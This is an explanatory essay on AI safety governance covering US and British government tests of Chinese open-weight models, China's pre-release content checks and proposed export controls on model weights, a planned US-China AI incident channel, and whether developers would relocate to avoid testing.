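Chinese developers have good reason to distrust these reports. CAISI's mission includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", according to the copy of its mandate on Longterm Wiki. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, included what NIST calls a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A government might reasonably want to know this before putting the model in schools, but the score has little to do with hacking or pathogens. A Chinese institute could also score American models on their agreement with the U.S. government.

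The publication record is also lopsided. Despite the reported June order to stop publishing assessments, CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

Still, the results don't read like propaganda. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks well. The finding that Kimi K3 trailed American models in hacking made it look less dangerous as well as less advanced. AISI's involvement makes the results more credible, although Britain is a close American ally. Above all, ExploitBench and the model weights are public, so a laboratory in Nairobi or Beijing can repeat the test. Outside laboratories can't repeat tests of closed American models with the safeguards turned off.

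### What China checks before release

Chinese developers face more compulsory checks before launch than American ones, but most of the checks concern what a model says. A 2024 technical standard for the security assessment under China's 2023 rules on generative AI services calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. When testers sample 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

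None of this measures how well a model can attack a network. The rules also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't seem to apply to a developer that just uploads weights for foreigners.

China has begun to deal with other dangers. A policy from May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Tribune. China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for agents. Chen reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that Chinese authorities started building a state-led safety benchmark in July. The risks it covers include data leaks and false answers, which are much milder than those that worry CAISI.

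China has no equivalent of CAISI. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, explain that several ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI, and that some lack technical skill. Many of the people with that skill work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin also describe a framework from Z.AI and the research group Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish "green" models in full. They release "yellow" models in stages, or keep them on their own servers while testers examine the weights. They hold back "red" models for review. The plan is sensible, and Beijing could hardly dismiss it as an American attempt to slow China down, because a Chinese developer helped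 write it.

Export controls are the closest thing to a legal check on the release of model weights. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft covers the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, meet the second. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover access over the internet to a model in China.

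The draft exempts weights that are already public and would allow new open-source exports once the exporter registers them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rule is known, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology and what for. According to ChinaTalk, a question about exports made without a contract may be aimed at open-weight releases. If so, Chinese officials now hear about some releases in advance, though the form isn't a safety test.

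Foreign governments see very little of the safety testing done in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and that only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and the total probably includes many minor versions that no one would test separately. China doesn't belong to the international network of testing institutes and has no known arrangement for sending its assessments to other governments.

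### The US and China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the proposal at their summit a few days later, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

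On 10 November Bessent still described the US-China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement included this. As of early December, neither government was known to have said the channel was working.

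The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest, as examples, an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Each government also needs to hear about incidents from its own companies before it can warn the other. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law requires American developers to report them. California does require it, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), so a Californian company may have to tell the state government about an incident that the federal government never hears about.

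Even a good warning system does not solve the main problem, because a warning comes after something has gone wrong. The system does not provide access to a model or require tests of the next one. Governments have agreed on warnings and safety rules separately before. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but did not adopt one on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

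Incident notices are especially weak for open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and uses it to attack a hospital, its developer, Moonshot, may never find out and couldn't shut off the downloaded copy. A country outside the agreement, such as Kenya, wouldn't get a warning either, because the channel links only two governments.

The Dialogue could do more than the channel. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods is much less than exchanging results, but it's a necessary start. If AISI and CAISI had found in July that Kimi K3 could break into company networks as reliably as the best American models, they would have had four days to persuade Beijing to hold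 back the weights, and Beijing would have had no agreed test for judging the request.

### If China stays out

An agreement between the United States and its allies would still cover the models where dangerous abilities usually appear first. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind them range from three to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. If testers find in March that a new American model can hack into water plants, Germany might have until at least June to fix the weaknesses in its own plants before an open-weight model can do the same. But the lag is an average, so a Chinese model could lead in one dangerous skill while trailing overall.

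Members could also share the work of testing outsiders' models. AISI and CAISI took a week to get useful results on Kimi K3, and China didn't have to sign any agreement. Germany, Japan and Kenya could each have tested the model in a different subject or language that week, and all of them could have read the results.

The usual objection is that China will catch up while everyone else runs tests. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Testing reduces a lead by less than a general slowdown does. A 30-day test uses up a third of a three-month lead, or a ninth of a nine-month one. The delay doesn't add up across models, because the developer keeps building the next model during the test. Each model comes out a month late,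 so the lead in released models shrinks by only one month in total.

A better objection is that users will switch to models that no member tested before release. Kenyan firms may download a Chinese model if the Californian company's models reach Kenya later, cost more and refuse more requests. The House committee found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance already attract American companies to Chinese models. Members could require government offices, hospitals and power companies to use tested models, whoever built them, and could publish their test results for Chinese models to inform other buyers.

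China objects to being left out, at least in its state press. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". China also resembles a host state, because a foreign model can attack its networks even if nobody in China is allowed to use it. Its state security minister warned in September that Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Members could offer China the same warning about water plants that Germany gets, in return for a few weeks' access to Chinese model weights before their release. The United States wouldn't like sharing that warning. But The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". If he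 is right, they may be more open to the trade than they were a year ago.

### If the United States stays out

An agreement without the United States would not cover most closed frontier models. If China joined, members would at least get early access to the best open-weight models. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, so other governments should plan for an agreement without it. The EU could still inspect models on its market, and AISI would still have its voluntary agreements with American developers. Kenya would not automatically share in either arrangement by joining the agreement.

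If both countries stayed out, members would examine few frontier models before release. They could still test public models together, agree on what their hospitals may buy, and build up a staff ready to test unreleased models when a developer gives them access. They could also make access to their markets depend on a test, which would matter to a company that wants to sell in Germany and Japan but not to one that gives its weights away. These measures would be useful, but they would work more like consumer testing than control over releases.

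### Would developers move?

Moving a frontier developer to another country is hard because it needs thousands of specialists and enormous data centres full of advanced chips, and the United States controls much of the chip supply. In November, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to such chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A company that left California to avoid a 30-day test could face similar limits on its access to chips abroad, and the United States could treat the transfer of its weights as an export.

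China also tries to stop companies from leaving. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. After a Chinese security review, the deal was reversed. Under the October draft, a similar sale would need an export licence, and ChinaTalk concludes that moving the company abroad wouldn't remove that requirement.

Moving a release to another country is far easier. The Californian company could have a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement publish the weights, and an engineer in Munich could download them immediately. An agreement should therefore apply to any model that a company based in a member country develops or controls, wherever the weights are first published. This rule matters less for hosted models, because the company itself has to serve users in Munich, and Germany can require a test before it sells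 there.

No frontier developer is known to have moved abroad to escape testing, but this shows little about what developers would do under stricter rules, because the tests so far have mostly been voluntary or limited to one market. The chips, the staff and the two governments' export controls are better reasons to expect developers to stay.
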